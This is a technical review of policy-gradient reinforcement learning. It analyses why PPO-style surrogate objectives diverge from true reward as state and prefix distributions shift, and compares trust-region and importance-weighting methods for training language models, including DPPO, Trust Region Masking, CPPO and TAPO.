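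where $\Delta$ is the initial distance from the best return and $c$ depends on the problem. The first term shrinks as $K$ grows, because the learner gets more steps out of the same data. The second is the price of the outdated surrogate. Going from 2 steps per batch to 10 divides the first term by 5 and multiplies the second by 57, though smaller steps can offset this. Döring and colleagues see the result as a case for reusing data, since the extra steps need no new samples and do little damage while the policy stays close to the old one. Their constant has to cover the worst case, so like the TRPO bound it doesn't give a usable step size.

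Reusing data from still older policies adds another difficulty. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) study PPO variants that keep the batches of several recent policies. Their improvement bounds contain penalties that don't depend on the new policy, so clipping the current update can't reduce them. Montenegro and colleagues recommend keeping the policies whose batches are reused close to one another.

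### Surrogate and true reward in trained robots

The examples so far are constructed. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how well the surrogate predicts the reward of real neural-network policies. They trained simulated robots with TRPO and PPO, collecting 2,048 steps per update. At several points during training, they varied the policy's parameters along the direction of the next update and along a random direction, and compared the objective the algorithm was maximising with the true reward at each setting. For the humanoid robot, they estimated the true reward from a million state-action pairs per point, so the estimate had little noise.

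Early in training, the surrogate and true reward surfaces had roughly the same shape. Later they often diverged, and moving in the direction that raised the surrogate frequently lowered the true reward. The robots still kept improving during training.

Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the comparison with several orders of magnitude more samples for the surrogate. TRPO's update directions now matched the true reward much more closely, but PPO's directions still consistently led to lower reward.

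The TRPO result suggests that state-distribution shift was not the main problem for that algorithm on the humanoid. A surrogate computed from more samples still uses the old policy's state visits, yet it pointed in roughly the right direction, so most of the earlier mismatch must have come from noise. With 2,048 samples, the noise was large enough that the estimated gradient sometimes had zero or even negative correlation with the true one. The TRPO limit on this task was 0.07, seven times the value in the original experiments.

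With many samples, noise is a much weaker explanation for PPO's failures, but the experiment doesn't show what caused them. PPO made ten passes over each batch, which gives the state visits more opportunity to shift. It also clipped the ratios, used a different optimiser from TRPO and, unlike the TRPO runs, normalised and clipped the rewards. Both algorithms used a value network to estimate advantages, and on another robot, a two-legged walker, the network's predictions were off by about 50%. To isolate the effect of the shift in state visits, an experiment would have to correct the surrogate's state weights and change nothing else.

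Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, repeats the 2018 findings as a warning to readers who train language models, but does not measure the surrogate against the true reward again. It is uncertain how well the findings apply to current training. Sanokowski and colleagues note that robot training now often collects data from thousands of simulated environments at once, which should reduce the noise but does not change the state weights.

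Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, isolates the state weights in a task small enough to compute exactly. The policy writes six tokens from a vocabulary of four, and the reward depends only on the last token. Siboni compared an old policy with altered copies of it by listing every possible sequence, and left out the clip. At an average KL divergence of 0.33, the surrogate's gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the true gradient (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet the predicted gain was wrong by at most 0.0003. A learner that compared predicted and actual gains would have seen almost no error, although its next step would have been nearly at a right angle to the true gradient. More data would not have corrected the step, because the calculation had no sampling noise.

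A KL divergence of 0.33 is 33 times TRPO's original limit, and Siboni found far less drift under ordinary conditions. In a factory-scheduling problem with published training settings, the policy moved so little between batches that correcting the state weights gave better results in only 4 of 60 paired comparisons. On an easy scheduling task with a clip of 0.2, the correction never helped, even when the learner made 128 passes over each batch. Siboni attributes this to the clip alone keeping the error small. The correction did help on harder tasks when the learner reused each batch heavily.

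These results are good evidence that clipping often limits the state-weight error, but they provide less evidence about rare disasters. Many of Siboni's scheduling runs give a reward of 1 for finishing on time and 0 for finishing late, so neglecting a state can lose at most the reward from one successful schedule. In the corridor, one unsafe action cancels the reward from ten safe ones.

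## Language models: when the states are prefixes

In Siboni's exactly computed task, responses were six tokens long. Language models in training often write thousands of tokens, so the policy has many more chances to drift, and there are too many states it might reach to list them all.

### One token changes every later state

Each token a model writes becomes part of the prefix, which is the state for its next choice. Because a prefix contains everything written so far, a single different token puts the model in different states until the end of the response.

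For a given prompt, the occupancy of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The ratio of the new occupancy to the old one is therefore the product of the tokens' probability ratios:

$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s_t)}{d_{\text{old}}(s_t)} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$ and $r_j$ is the ratio for token $j$. If every ratio along a prefix is 1.01, the new policy reaches that prefix 2.7 times as often after 100 tokens and about 21,000 times as often after 1,000. If every ratio is 0.99, it reaches the prefix only 0.00004 times as often after 1,000 tokens. All these ratios are well inside a PPO band of 0.8 to 1.2, which limits each token's ratio but not the product.

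These products can overstate the danger. "So x = 4" and "Thus x = 4" are different prefixes, but a model will probably continue from both in the same way and with the same success. The value of $g$ is then about the same at both, so moving visits from one wording to the other does little harm. The harm comes from prefixes that have become common and that the new policy continues badly.

### What the surrogate leaves out

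Qi and colleagues derive an exact formula for the error in this setting. Let $R$ be the reward for the whole response. If the old policy can produce every response the new one can, then reweighting the old responses by the product of all their token ratios gives the new policy's expected reward, so

$$\text{true gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[R\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T - 1)\big].$$

For two tokens, $r_1 r_2 - 1 = (r_1 - 1)\,r_2 + (r_2 - 1)$. Repeating this step for a response of $T$ tokens gives one term per token, $(r_t - 1)$ times the product of all *later* ratios. The surrogate replaces each of those products with 1:

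$$\text{surrogate gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - 1)\Big].$$

The difference between the two is what the surrogate drops:

$$\text{true gain} = \text{surrogate gain} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - 1)\big(1 - r_{t+1} \cdots r_T\big)\Big].$$

The earlier one-parameter example is a language model with two tokens, "left" and "right", in which an initial "left" ends the response. At $p = 1$, the ratio is 100 for "right" and 0 for "left".

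| Response | Old probability | Reward | Weight in the surrogate gain | Weight in the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.99 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| right, left | 0.0099 | 1 | 98 | −1 |
| right, right | 0.0001 | −10 | 198 | 9,999 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the same gains as before, 0.277 predicted and −10.50 true. The surrogate gives "right, left" a large positive weight because its first token has become 100 times as likely, even though the new policy never writes "left" after "right". It also gives "right, right" far too little weight because it adds the two changes instead of multiplying them.

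The later ratios correct the outdated action values because they account for how the new policy will continue. Expanding the product from the other end gives the same total, but the terms contain the *earlier* ratios instead, which are the occupancy ratios of the prefixes.

Qi and colleagues then bound the dropped term in two ways. Let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward, $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation distance at any prefix, and $\bar D$ the distance added up over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses. The true gain is at least

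$$\text{surrogate gain} - 2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2 \quad\text{and at least}\quad \text{surrogate gain} - 4\xi\, \bar D.$$

They recommend the average form for long responses because it doesn't grow with $T^2$, but it can never certify an improvement. At each token position, the new policy shifts an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance from some tokens to others. The action values of these tokens differ by at most $2\xi$, so the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi\bar D$. Subtracting $4\xi\bar D$ leaves a lower bound of at most $-2\xi\bar D$. The true gain is always at least $-2\xi\bar D$, which can be shown without the surrogate. The two policies can share random numbers so that their responses differ with probability at most $\bar D$, and a different response lowers the reward by at most $2\xi$.

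The other form can certify an improvement only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. This threshold is about 0.024% for 4,096 tokens and 0.006% for 16,384.

### Why the data are off-policy from the start

In the simulated-robot experiments, the old policy was the policy before the update. Language-model training usually has a further gap, because a fast inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, while a separate training framework such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients across many processors. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, which is called the *training–inference mismatch*.

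Li and colleagues trace the difference between the two programs' probabilities to rounding. The result of computer addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, and the two programs add in different orders and store numbers at different precisions. For most tokens the effect is tiny, but it can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. In their example, a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The ratio is then about 900 or 1/900, depending on which program wrote the response.

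Other differences come from methods that save time. Systems that generate and train in parallel may learn from responses produced by weights several updates old, and many systems divide each batch into several updates. In their largest runs, Qi and colleagues used each batch of 256 prompts for eight updates.

Several reports in 2025 connected the mismatch with failed training runs. Qi and colleagues cite *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* by Yao, Liu and colleagues (August) and *When Speed Kills Stability* by Liu, Li and colleagues (September), the second of which links the mismatch to collapse. Some proposed remedies change the software. One group, which overlaps with Qi and colleagues, used a more precise number format. Another recorded the router's choices during generation and repeated them during training, a method called rollout router replay. Qi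 and colleagues consider such fixes useful but limited, because they can depend on particular software or models and because fast low-precision generation will always leave some mismatch.

The mismatch removes one of the surrogate's main advantages, which is that its slope is exact at the policy that generated the data. If the training program and the inference engine assign different probabilities to tokens, optimisation starts from a different policy, and even the first step on a fresh batch may point in a slightly wrong direction. Using the inference engine's probabilities in the ratio corrects for the choice of each token but does not reweight the prefixes.

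Small disagreements also accumulate over a response. If the two programs' probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.001 at every token, the coupling argument guarantees only that about 2% of their 4,096-token responses will be identical.

The mismatch can also change during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats it as partly a problem of optimisation rather than a fixed numerical error. Its remedy, halving the learning rate at regular intervals down to a set minimum, kept the mismatch at a safe level and training stable. Smaller steps would not obviously help if the cause were purely numerical. The result is consistent with a feedback loop in which training moves the weights to values where the two programs disagree more.

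### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues sought an error bound that remains useful for long responses. They start from the classical argument, which multiplies the largest possible $g$ by the largest possible shift in prefixes at each token and sums the products. For rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most $10^{-4}$ at every prefix, this gives an error bound of 1,677.

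They improve the factor that measures the shift in prefixes. The classical bound lets this factor grow by the same amount with every token, even past 1, the largest possible total variation distance. KL divergences add up along a response, but by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance grows at most with the square root of their sum. The shift at any one token also can't exceed the distance between the two policies' distributions over complete responses.

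| Limit on the shift in prefixes | Error bound at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|
| Grows equally with each token, without a cap | 1,677 |
| Grows equally with each token, capped at 1 | 114 |
| Grows with the square root of the number of tokens | 35 |
| Calculated from a KL of 0.01 for the whole response | 8.2 |
| Total variation of 0.05 for the whole response | 4.1 |

The last row also assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.005 at each token, instead of the 0.0071 that the KL limit implies. Under the same assumption, the classical bound would be 839, so the new bound is about 200 times smaller, not 409 times as Li and colleagues report.

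They call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but an error of 4.1 is more than four times the whole range of the reward. The assumptions in the last row alone imply a much tighter bound. If the two distributions over responses differ by at most 0.05 and every reward is between 0 and 1, the true gain must lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

The bound also can't certify an improvement in this example, because the predicted gain would have to exceed 4.1. All action values lie between 0 and 1, so moving 0.005 of the probability changes $g$ by at most 0.005, but Li and colleagues allow for a change of 0.01. Correcting this halves the error bound to about 2.05. The predicted gain differs from the true gain by no more than this bound, so the predicted gain can't exceed about 2.1. In general, Li and colleagues' last bound is tighter than the simple limit from whole-response total variation only when the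 distance at each token is below $1/(4T)$, or 0.006% for 4,096 tokens.

Their training method, *Trust Region Masking*, has a simple rule:

1. Store the rollout policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token.
2. Compute the KL divergence from the new policy at each of those prefixes.
3. If the divergence exceeds a limit anywhere in a response, leave the entire response out of the update.

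The method still divides the gradient by the original number of responses, so rejected responses contribute zero. Li and colleagues drop whole responses because removing a single token's gradient doesn't bring the two policies closer, and the token remains in the prefix of every later token. A second version limits the average divergence over a response, and the two limits can be combined.

The guarantee requires the limit to hold at every reachable prefix, including those missing from the batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if this condition holds, the rule rejects nothing and is redundant. If it fails, the error bound no longer applies, and the masked objective can differ greatly from the surrogate even when rejections are rare, because rejected responses tend to have extreme ratios. They therefore propose masking only as a test of the condition and as protection against destructive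 gradients. They recommend keeping acceptance above 70%, although a single rejected response proves that the condition is false.

A separate guarantee does not require the condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the certified gain. A 30% rejection rate lowers the certified gain by 0.3, before any other penalty, when the maximum possible reward is 1.

Longer responses are also more likely to fail the test. If each token has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of exceeding the limit, the rule accepts about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens but 19% of those with 16,384. This penalises long reasoning whether or not it is good. Li and colleagues describe variants that avoid this bias by averaging the deviations over the response, but these variants have weaker guarantees.

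They tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. vLLM generated the responses and FSDP handled the training. The test problems came from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For each response, they tracked how far the average log-probabilities per token differed between vLLM and FSDP. PPO's clipping produced a larger gap and worse scores than token-level ratios without clipping. Masking with a limit of 0.05 on the maximum KL, or 0.001 on the average KL, kept the gap bounded while scores rose. When the limits were doubled, neither was enough alone, but masking worked when both were applied.

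The maximum KL in this experiment was 0.05, which is 500 times the $10^{-4}$ in the theoretical example. At 4,096 tokens, the classical error bound for a KL of 0.05 is over 800,000. Masking did stabilise the run, but the guarantee can't explain why.

### Limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) as an alternative to clipping the sampled token's ratio. Like PPO's clip, DPPO can block only moves that take the token's ratio further from 1. It blocks them only if the old and new distributions over the next token already differ by more than a limit.

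Computing the distance over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single outcome. The distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. For the rare token in the paper's earlier example, this is 0.0099, so DPPO lets its probability keep rising, although PPO would stop it. For the dominant token, the distance is 0.19, so a limit of 0.15 blocks any further fall, but the limit of 0.2 used in most of the paper's large runs does not.

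The simple version can miss probability moving among tokens the model did not sample. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most likely tokens, which held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. Tracking them made little difference to the results.

The stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already sometimes solve. A stable training method should bring its score close to 100%. Methods that used ratios without a trust region collapsed, even at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, as the mismatch between the two programs grew. DPPO kept the mismatch low and came close to a perfect score.

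The result depended on measuring the change from the inference engine's own probabilities. Many systems instead recompute the old probabilities in the training program and limit the change from those, which leaves out the mismatch between the two programs. DPPO collapsed when Qi and colleagues switched it to the recomputed probabilities. Using the inference engine's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they put at about 25% of training compute.

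Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. Starting from an unstable method, they blocked only updates that would further lower a token's probability after it had dropped by at least 0.5. This prevented collapse while blocking at most 0.5% of updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent collapse, and neither did measuring the drop from the recomputed probabilities. They suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability may damage what it has learned.

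Larger runs compared DPPO with GRPO, using a slightly raised upper clip, and with CISPO, which caps large ratios but keeps every token. The models were trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2024 and 2025. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, CISPO collapsed without router replay. GRPO collapsed on a version of the model that had already learned to reason at length. DPPO remained stable in all five settings and reached higher scores. It scored higher without router replay than the other methods did with it.

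A separate test used a learned reward model instead of automatic checks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, DPPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate from 59.4% to 80.9%, while GRPO reached 77.1%. Without the length adjustment, DPPO's lead was larger, 79.9% to 72.2%.

Part of DPPO's advantage probably comes from loosening PPO's limit on changes to low-probability tokens. When Qi and colleagues removed PPO's clip only for tokens that had a probability below 0.1 under the old policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned considerably faster. The tokens that PPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often begin a new step of reasoning. Letting the probabilities of these tokens change more freely can raise scores without reducing the error in the prefix weights.

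### Stricter limits early in the response

DPPO applies the same limit to every token. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this ignores the structure of the error formula. The term for token $t$ contains the ratios of all later tokens, so an early change can combine with many more changes than a late one. In their bound, the penalty for a change is proportional to the number of tokens still to come, and a change at the last token adds no error.

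Their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO), uses the same distances as DPPO but distributes the allowance differently. The limit on each token rises gradually through the response, for example from 0.15 at the start to about 0.19 at the end. There is also a budget for the prefix. With weights $w_j$ that fall from 1 to 0.8 and distances $D_j$, a token may move further away only if

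$$w_t D_t \;\le\; \min\Big(\delta,\;\; \delta + \delta_b \sum_{j<t} w_j - \sum_{j<t} w_j D_j\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the basic limit and $\delta_b$ is the average drift allowed along the prefix. This example ignores the weights. Suppose $\delta = 0.15$, $\delta_b = 0.015$ and the model has written 100 tokens, so the budget so far is $100 \times 0.015 = 1.5$. If the distances add up to less than 1.5, the next token has the full limit of 0.15. If they add up to 1.6, its limit falls to 0.05.

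The budget still allows a lot of drift. With a distance of 0.015 at every token, the coupling argument guarantees only a 22% chance that the policies agree through the first 100 tokens. For responses of 8,000 tokens with rewards of at most 1, the penalty in Mao and colleagues' theorem is about 360,000, compared with 2.9 million for a uniform limit of 0.15. The eightfold difference helps compare the two rules, but both penalties are far too large for either bound to certify an improvement.

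The theorem also assumes that the policies stay within the limits. CPPO, like DPPO, only stops some tokens from pushing the policy further away. Other tokens and shared parameters can still move it, as they can with PPO's clip. For base models, Mao and colleagues set the budget from the 90th percentile of each response's own distances, within a fixed range, to avoid suppressing exploration early in training. A response that has drifted more can therefore receive a larger budget, up to twice the minimum.

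They compared seven methods on four Qwen3 models. The scores below are the average percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 16 attempts per problem. Each score comes from the method's best checkpoint within the same number of training steps. MinPRO adds a correction based on the ratios of earlier tokens, and TRM stands for Trust Region Masking.

| Model | CPPO | DPPO | MinPRO | CISPO | GRPO | TRM, average | TRM, maximum |
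|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 31.88 | 28.19 | 27.71 | 28.82 | 27.91 | 26.87 | 25.21 |
| 1.7B-Base | 12.78 | 10.90 | 11.04 | 11.87 | 8.89 | 11.70 | 9.72 |
| 8B-Base | 31.11 | 28.89 | 29.72 | 29.58 | 23.96 | 27.98 | 26.73 |
| 30B-A3B-Base | 54.79 | 49.23 | 48.12 | collapsed | 38.19 | 48.96 | 20.27 |

CPPO has the best score on every model. Its lead over the next-best method ranges from 0.91 points on the small base model to 5.56 on the largest. The three exams contain 90 problems in total, so 0.91 points is less than one problem, and choosing the best checkpoint on the same problems inflates all the scores somewhat. The lead on the largest model is stronger evidence. That model is the only one with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, for which the theory predicts the greatest benefit, but it also differs from the others in size and architecture.

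Masking by the maximum scored barely half as much as GRPO on that model. This may be because of its bias against long responses, since a long response from a mixture-of-experts model has many chances to include a token that exceeds the limit. Masking by the average, which doesn't have this bias, scored 48.96.

### Is the change in prefixes to blame for collapse?

These experiments are strong evidence that limiting the gap between the rollout policy and the new policy keeps training stable. The reason is much less clear. All three papers justify their methods with bounds on the error from changed prefixes, but several of the failures they report could occur even if the prefixes did not change.

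In a task where each response is a single token, the prefix is always the prompt, so the surrogate is exact. A routing flip could still give a token a ratio of 900, and if its advantage were negative, PPO's one-sided clip would leave the huge penalty in place. Li and colleagues describe this kind of gradient as one reason for instability. The rare updates that Qi and colleagues found to be responsible for collapse could also occur in a single-token task and do harm there, by pushing down a token that rightly had a high probability.

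A growing gap between the two programs also fits more than one explanation. The gap could shift the prefixes and so make the surrogate misleading. It could also add errors to the gradients, which then move the weights into regions where the gap is even wider. A trust region or the falling learning rate in *Beyond Precision* would help in both cases.

The best evidence that the prefixes play a role comes from one of Mao and colleagues' ablations, or tests that remove or alter one part of a method. They randomly shuffled the limits that CPPO assigns to the positions in a response. This kept the same number of strict and loose limits, but the strict ones no longer came first. The model scored worse than with the original order. Noise at individual tokens would not by itself explain why the order matters, whereas the error formula predicts that early changes do more harm.

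In other ablations on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, the position weights and the prefix budget each improved on DPPO, and combining them worked best. But the budget could help for another reason, such as removing the noisiest parts of a response. Early tokens may also need caution because they often set the whole approach to a problem, so bad changes there would be harmful even if the surrogate weighted every prefix correctly.

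These experiments track rewards, test scores and the gap between policies over whole training runs, but they don't compare each update's predicted gain with its actual gain. When a method prevents collapse, the results therefore don't show whether it reduced the prefix error, the noise in the gradients or both.

### Changing one decision or the whole policy

For a language model, the surrogate gain is the sum of the gains from switching to the new policy at each position in the response separately, with the old policy choosing all the other tokens. The true gain comes from switching at every position at once.

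In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse the difference for models that use tools over several conversation turns. Their method selects one call to the model, such as the one after a missing tool becomes available, and trains only on the reply to that call. They compare the fully updated policy with a hybrid that uses the updated model for the selected call and the old model for all other calls.

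If training changes behaviour only at the selected call, the hybrid and the updated policy are identical, so an exact estimate of the hybrid's gain equals the updated policy's true gain, however large the change. This is the single-decision case again, in which the surrogate makes no error.

But applying the loss to one reply doesn't confine the change to that reply, because every call uses the same parameters. Let $D_{\text{out}}$ be the KL divergence between the updated and old policies, added up over all the other calls and averaged over conversations produced by the *updated* policy. If no return is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, Chen and colleagues prove that

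$$\big|\,\text{true gain} - \text{hybrid's gain}\,\big| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sqrt{2 D_{\text{out}}}.$$

With returns between −1 and 1, a $D_{\text{out}}$ of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.2. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 would require a $D_{\text{out}}$ below 0.00005. The formula doesn't include the size of the change at the selected call.

The experiments used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. In one group of tasks, the model needs a tool that becomes available only on the next turn, so it should wait and then call the tool. Training a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on its reply after the tool appeared raised accuracy from 14.0% to 28.3%, averaged over four runs. Training it on the reply before the tool appeared lowered accuracy to 9.5% in a single run.

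In another group, the user initially leaves out a piece of information that the tool needs. Training the earlier reply raised the score from 43.5% to 47.3%, while training the later reply raised it to 44.5%. To choose which reply to train, Chen and colleagues tried several replies at the same point in a conversation, continued each one several times, and measured how much of the variation in reward came from the reply itself. In both groups, the reply with more such variation was the better one to train.

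These results are about finding a useful training signal and don't test the bound on drift. When Chen and colleagues kept the reward for the whole conversation and restricted only which replies received gradients, accuracy on the missing-information tasks barely changed. The improvement therefore seems to depend on a reward specific to the selected reply.

Some longer runs do show effects beyond the selected calls. Between steps 30 and 45, Gemma kept improving on its training tasks, but its accuracy on two groups of other tasks fell from 72% to 68% and from 61% to 53%. In a run with a larger Nemotron model, the score on the training domain rose until step 35, but the benchmark score peaked at step 15. Chen and colleagues say these curves don't measure $D_{\text{out}}$. The declines may come from changed behaviour on other tasks, as in the earlier examples of parameter sharing, rather than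 from changed calls within the same conversation.

Measuring $D_{\text{out}}$ requires generating complete new conversations with the updated model. The KL divergence that most training software reports is an average over tokens in the training responses, so it can stay small even when the other calls in new conversations change a lot.

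## Correcting or limiting the change in visited states

The surrogate's error is the sum, over all states, of the change in visits times the expected advantage. Running the new policy shows how its visits have changed. Where that is too slow or too dangerous, a learner can estimate the new visits from old data, keep them close to the old ones, or start training episodes in states that the policy would otherwise rarely reach.

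### Fresh data after small steps

The simplest remedy is to take a small step, run the new policy and build a new surrogate from the results. Because the error grows with the square of the step, several small steps produce less total error than one large step covering the same distance. In the one-parameter example, the error is 11 times the square of the step's length. If the policy goes from $p = 0.01$ to the best value, about 0.0227, in one step, the surrogate overstates the gain by 0.0018, which is as large as the true gain. With ten equal steps and a new surrogate for each, the total overstatement is 0.00018.

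If each update changes $p$ by $\eta$ times the current slope, $0.5 - 22p$, the learner approaches 0.0227 for any $\eta$ below about 0.09.

With sampled slopes, $\eta$ has to be much smaller. With $\eta = 0.01$, a single batch of 1,000 episodes containing a −10 would push $p$ from 0.01 to zero, after which the policy never goes right and can't learn that it sometimes should. With $\eta = 0.001$, the noise mostly averages out, but the learner needs about 100 updates, or 100,000 episodes, to cover 90% of the distance and gain 0.0018 per episode. More than 30 of those episodes would end in the −10.

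Rarer and larger losses are harder still. Suppose going right twice loses 1,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is still 10, but in roughly three runs out of four the learner would pass the break-even point of 0.035 without seeing a loss.

Fresh data also come from the states the policy visits, so they provide little information about states it seldom reaches. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists reaching useful prefixes often enough as a separate condition for a model to learn from its own responses. Kakade and Langford's two-state learner got stuck on its plateau even with infinitely small steps.

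### Multiplying the ratios along a trajectory

Old data can give the true gain exactly if the weights include every action that led to a state. Tomczak and colleagues write the gain as

$$\text{true gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_0 r_1 \cdots r_t\, A_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The surrogate keeps only the ratio $r_t$ and drops the earlier ratios, which correct for the difference in how often the new and old policies reach $s_t$. Any such reweighting requires the old policy to give nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take.

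At $p = 1$ in the one-parameter example, an episode that goes right twice has a weight of $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. It happens once in 10,000 episodes, so on average it contributes the full −10.89, which the surrogate reduces to −0.109. But a typical batch contains no such episode and gives an estimated gain of about +0.4, even with exact advantages. A batch with one such episode gives about −109. The estimates average to the correct −10.50 over many batches, but no single batch gives an estimate close to that value.

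The product of the ratios varies much more over longer trajectories. A hundred ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 83 million, and a hundred ratios of 0.8 to about 0.0000000002. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (TAPO) derives the variance of this product for language models, assuming that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the product is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000.

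Some of this noise is avoidable. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. The ratios of later tokens average to one and only add variance. Their method, CTPO, therefore weights token $t$ by the product of the first $t$ ratios. When the two policies are close and the ratios are independent, the variance of this weight is about $t/H$ of the variance for the whole response, where $H$ is the response's length, so the reduction is largest for early tokens.

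This argument requires the token-level advantages of the policy being updated. In practice, CTPO and TAPO score every token using the reward for the complete response, which the old policy finished writing. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the bias into parts due to the prefix, the token and the continuation, and finds that all three are first-order in the difference between the log-probabilities from the training and inference programs. Correcting for the prefix does not remove the part due to the continuation.

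In the one-parameter example, suppose a learner always gives state 2 its correct new weight but keeps the old policy's advantages and treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then $0.39 - 11p$, so the learner stops at $p = 0.0355$, exactly where the true gain has fallen back to zero. This is far better than the uncorrected surrogate, which sends $p$ to 1, but the learner still ends with no improvement over the old policy. Computing the gain correctly requires either the new visits or the new action values, but computing its gradient correctly requires both, unless the learner also accounts for how the weights change with the policy.

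TAPO replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean, so a hundred ratios of 1.2 get a weight of 1.2 instead of 83 million. The variance then falls with length, but the weight is no longer the occupancy ratio. Zhang, Ye and colleagues raise this objection to GSPO, an earlier method that takes the geometric mean over the entire response. TAPO also narrows its clipping band for later tokens, while CTPO widens its own. These choices are consistent because TAPO's average of log-ratios varies less as independent terms are added, while CTPO's sum varies more.

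TAPO reports average scores up to 48% higher than GRPO's in mathematics and up to 12% higher in coding. It kept improving in runs where GRPO and GSPO collapsed as responses grew longer. The prefix correction probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because on Qwen3-8B-Base, two GRPO variants that correct only individual tokens, DAPO and DCPO, already beat GRPO's mathematics average by 25%. CTPO had a higher average than GRPO and GSPO on two Qwen3 models that used Python to solve mathematics problems.

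The case for correcting prefixes is strongest when the data are old. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) finds that token-level ratios often work close to the old policy but lead to instability or collapse far from it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a two-token example of how such ratios can miss a change in visited states. After a certain first token, both policies always write the same second token, so the second token's ratio is 1 even if the new policy almost never writes that first token. Training therefore still gives full weight to the state after that first token.

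Even a one-token correction can be noisy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives variance bounds for the mismatch between the inference and training programs, and the bound is more than twenty times as large with exact token ratios as without them. The paper truncates the ratios to limit this variance and leaves the prefixes uncorrected.

### Learning one weight per state

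Correcting the surrogate requires knowing only how often the new policy reaches each state, not the route it takes, so trajectory ratios carry more information than necessary. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with states arranged in a circle. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability. The product of the action ratios varies enormously over a long run, but both policies visit all the states equally often, so the correct weight for every state is 1.

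To find the weights in general, they use the fact that visits must balance. Every visit to a state is either the start of an episode or follows a visit to some other state. Let $w(s) = d_{\text{new}}(s)/d_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the *occupancy ratio*, $d_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to $s'$. Then

$$w(s')\,d_{\text{old}}(s') = d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, w(s)\, r(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

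The learner can estimate everything here except $w$ from old transitions and starting states. Checking each state separately is impractical, since a log may contain only one transition into a given state. Liu, Tang and colleagues instead multiply the imbalance at each state by a test function and add up the results. With the right weights, the total is zero for every test function. They therefore choose $w$ to minimise the largest total over a chosen family of test functions.

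In the one-parameter example at $p = 1$, the balance gives state 2 a weight of 100. A typical batch has ten visits to state 2, enough for a rough estimate. With exact advantages, this weight turns the −0.109 in the surrogate into the correct −10.89. But a typical batch has no example of going right in state 2, and correcting the state weight doesn't add one. If the batch never visits a state, there are no samples to weight, and if the old policy could never reach that state, the ratio is infinite.

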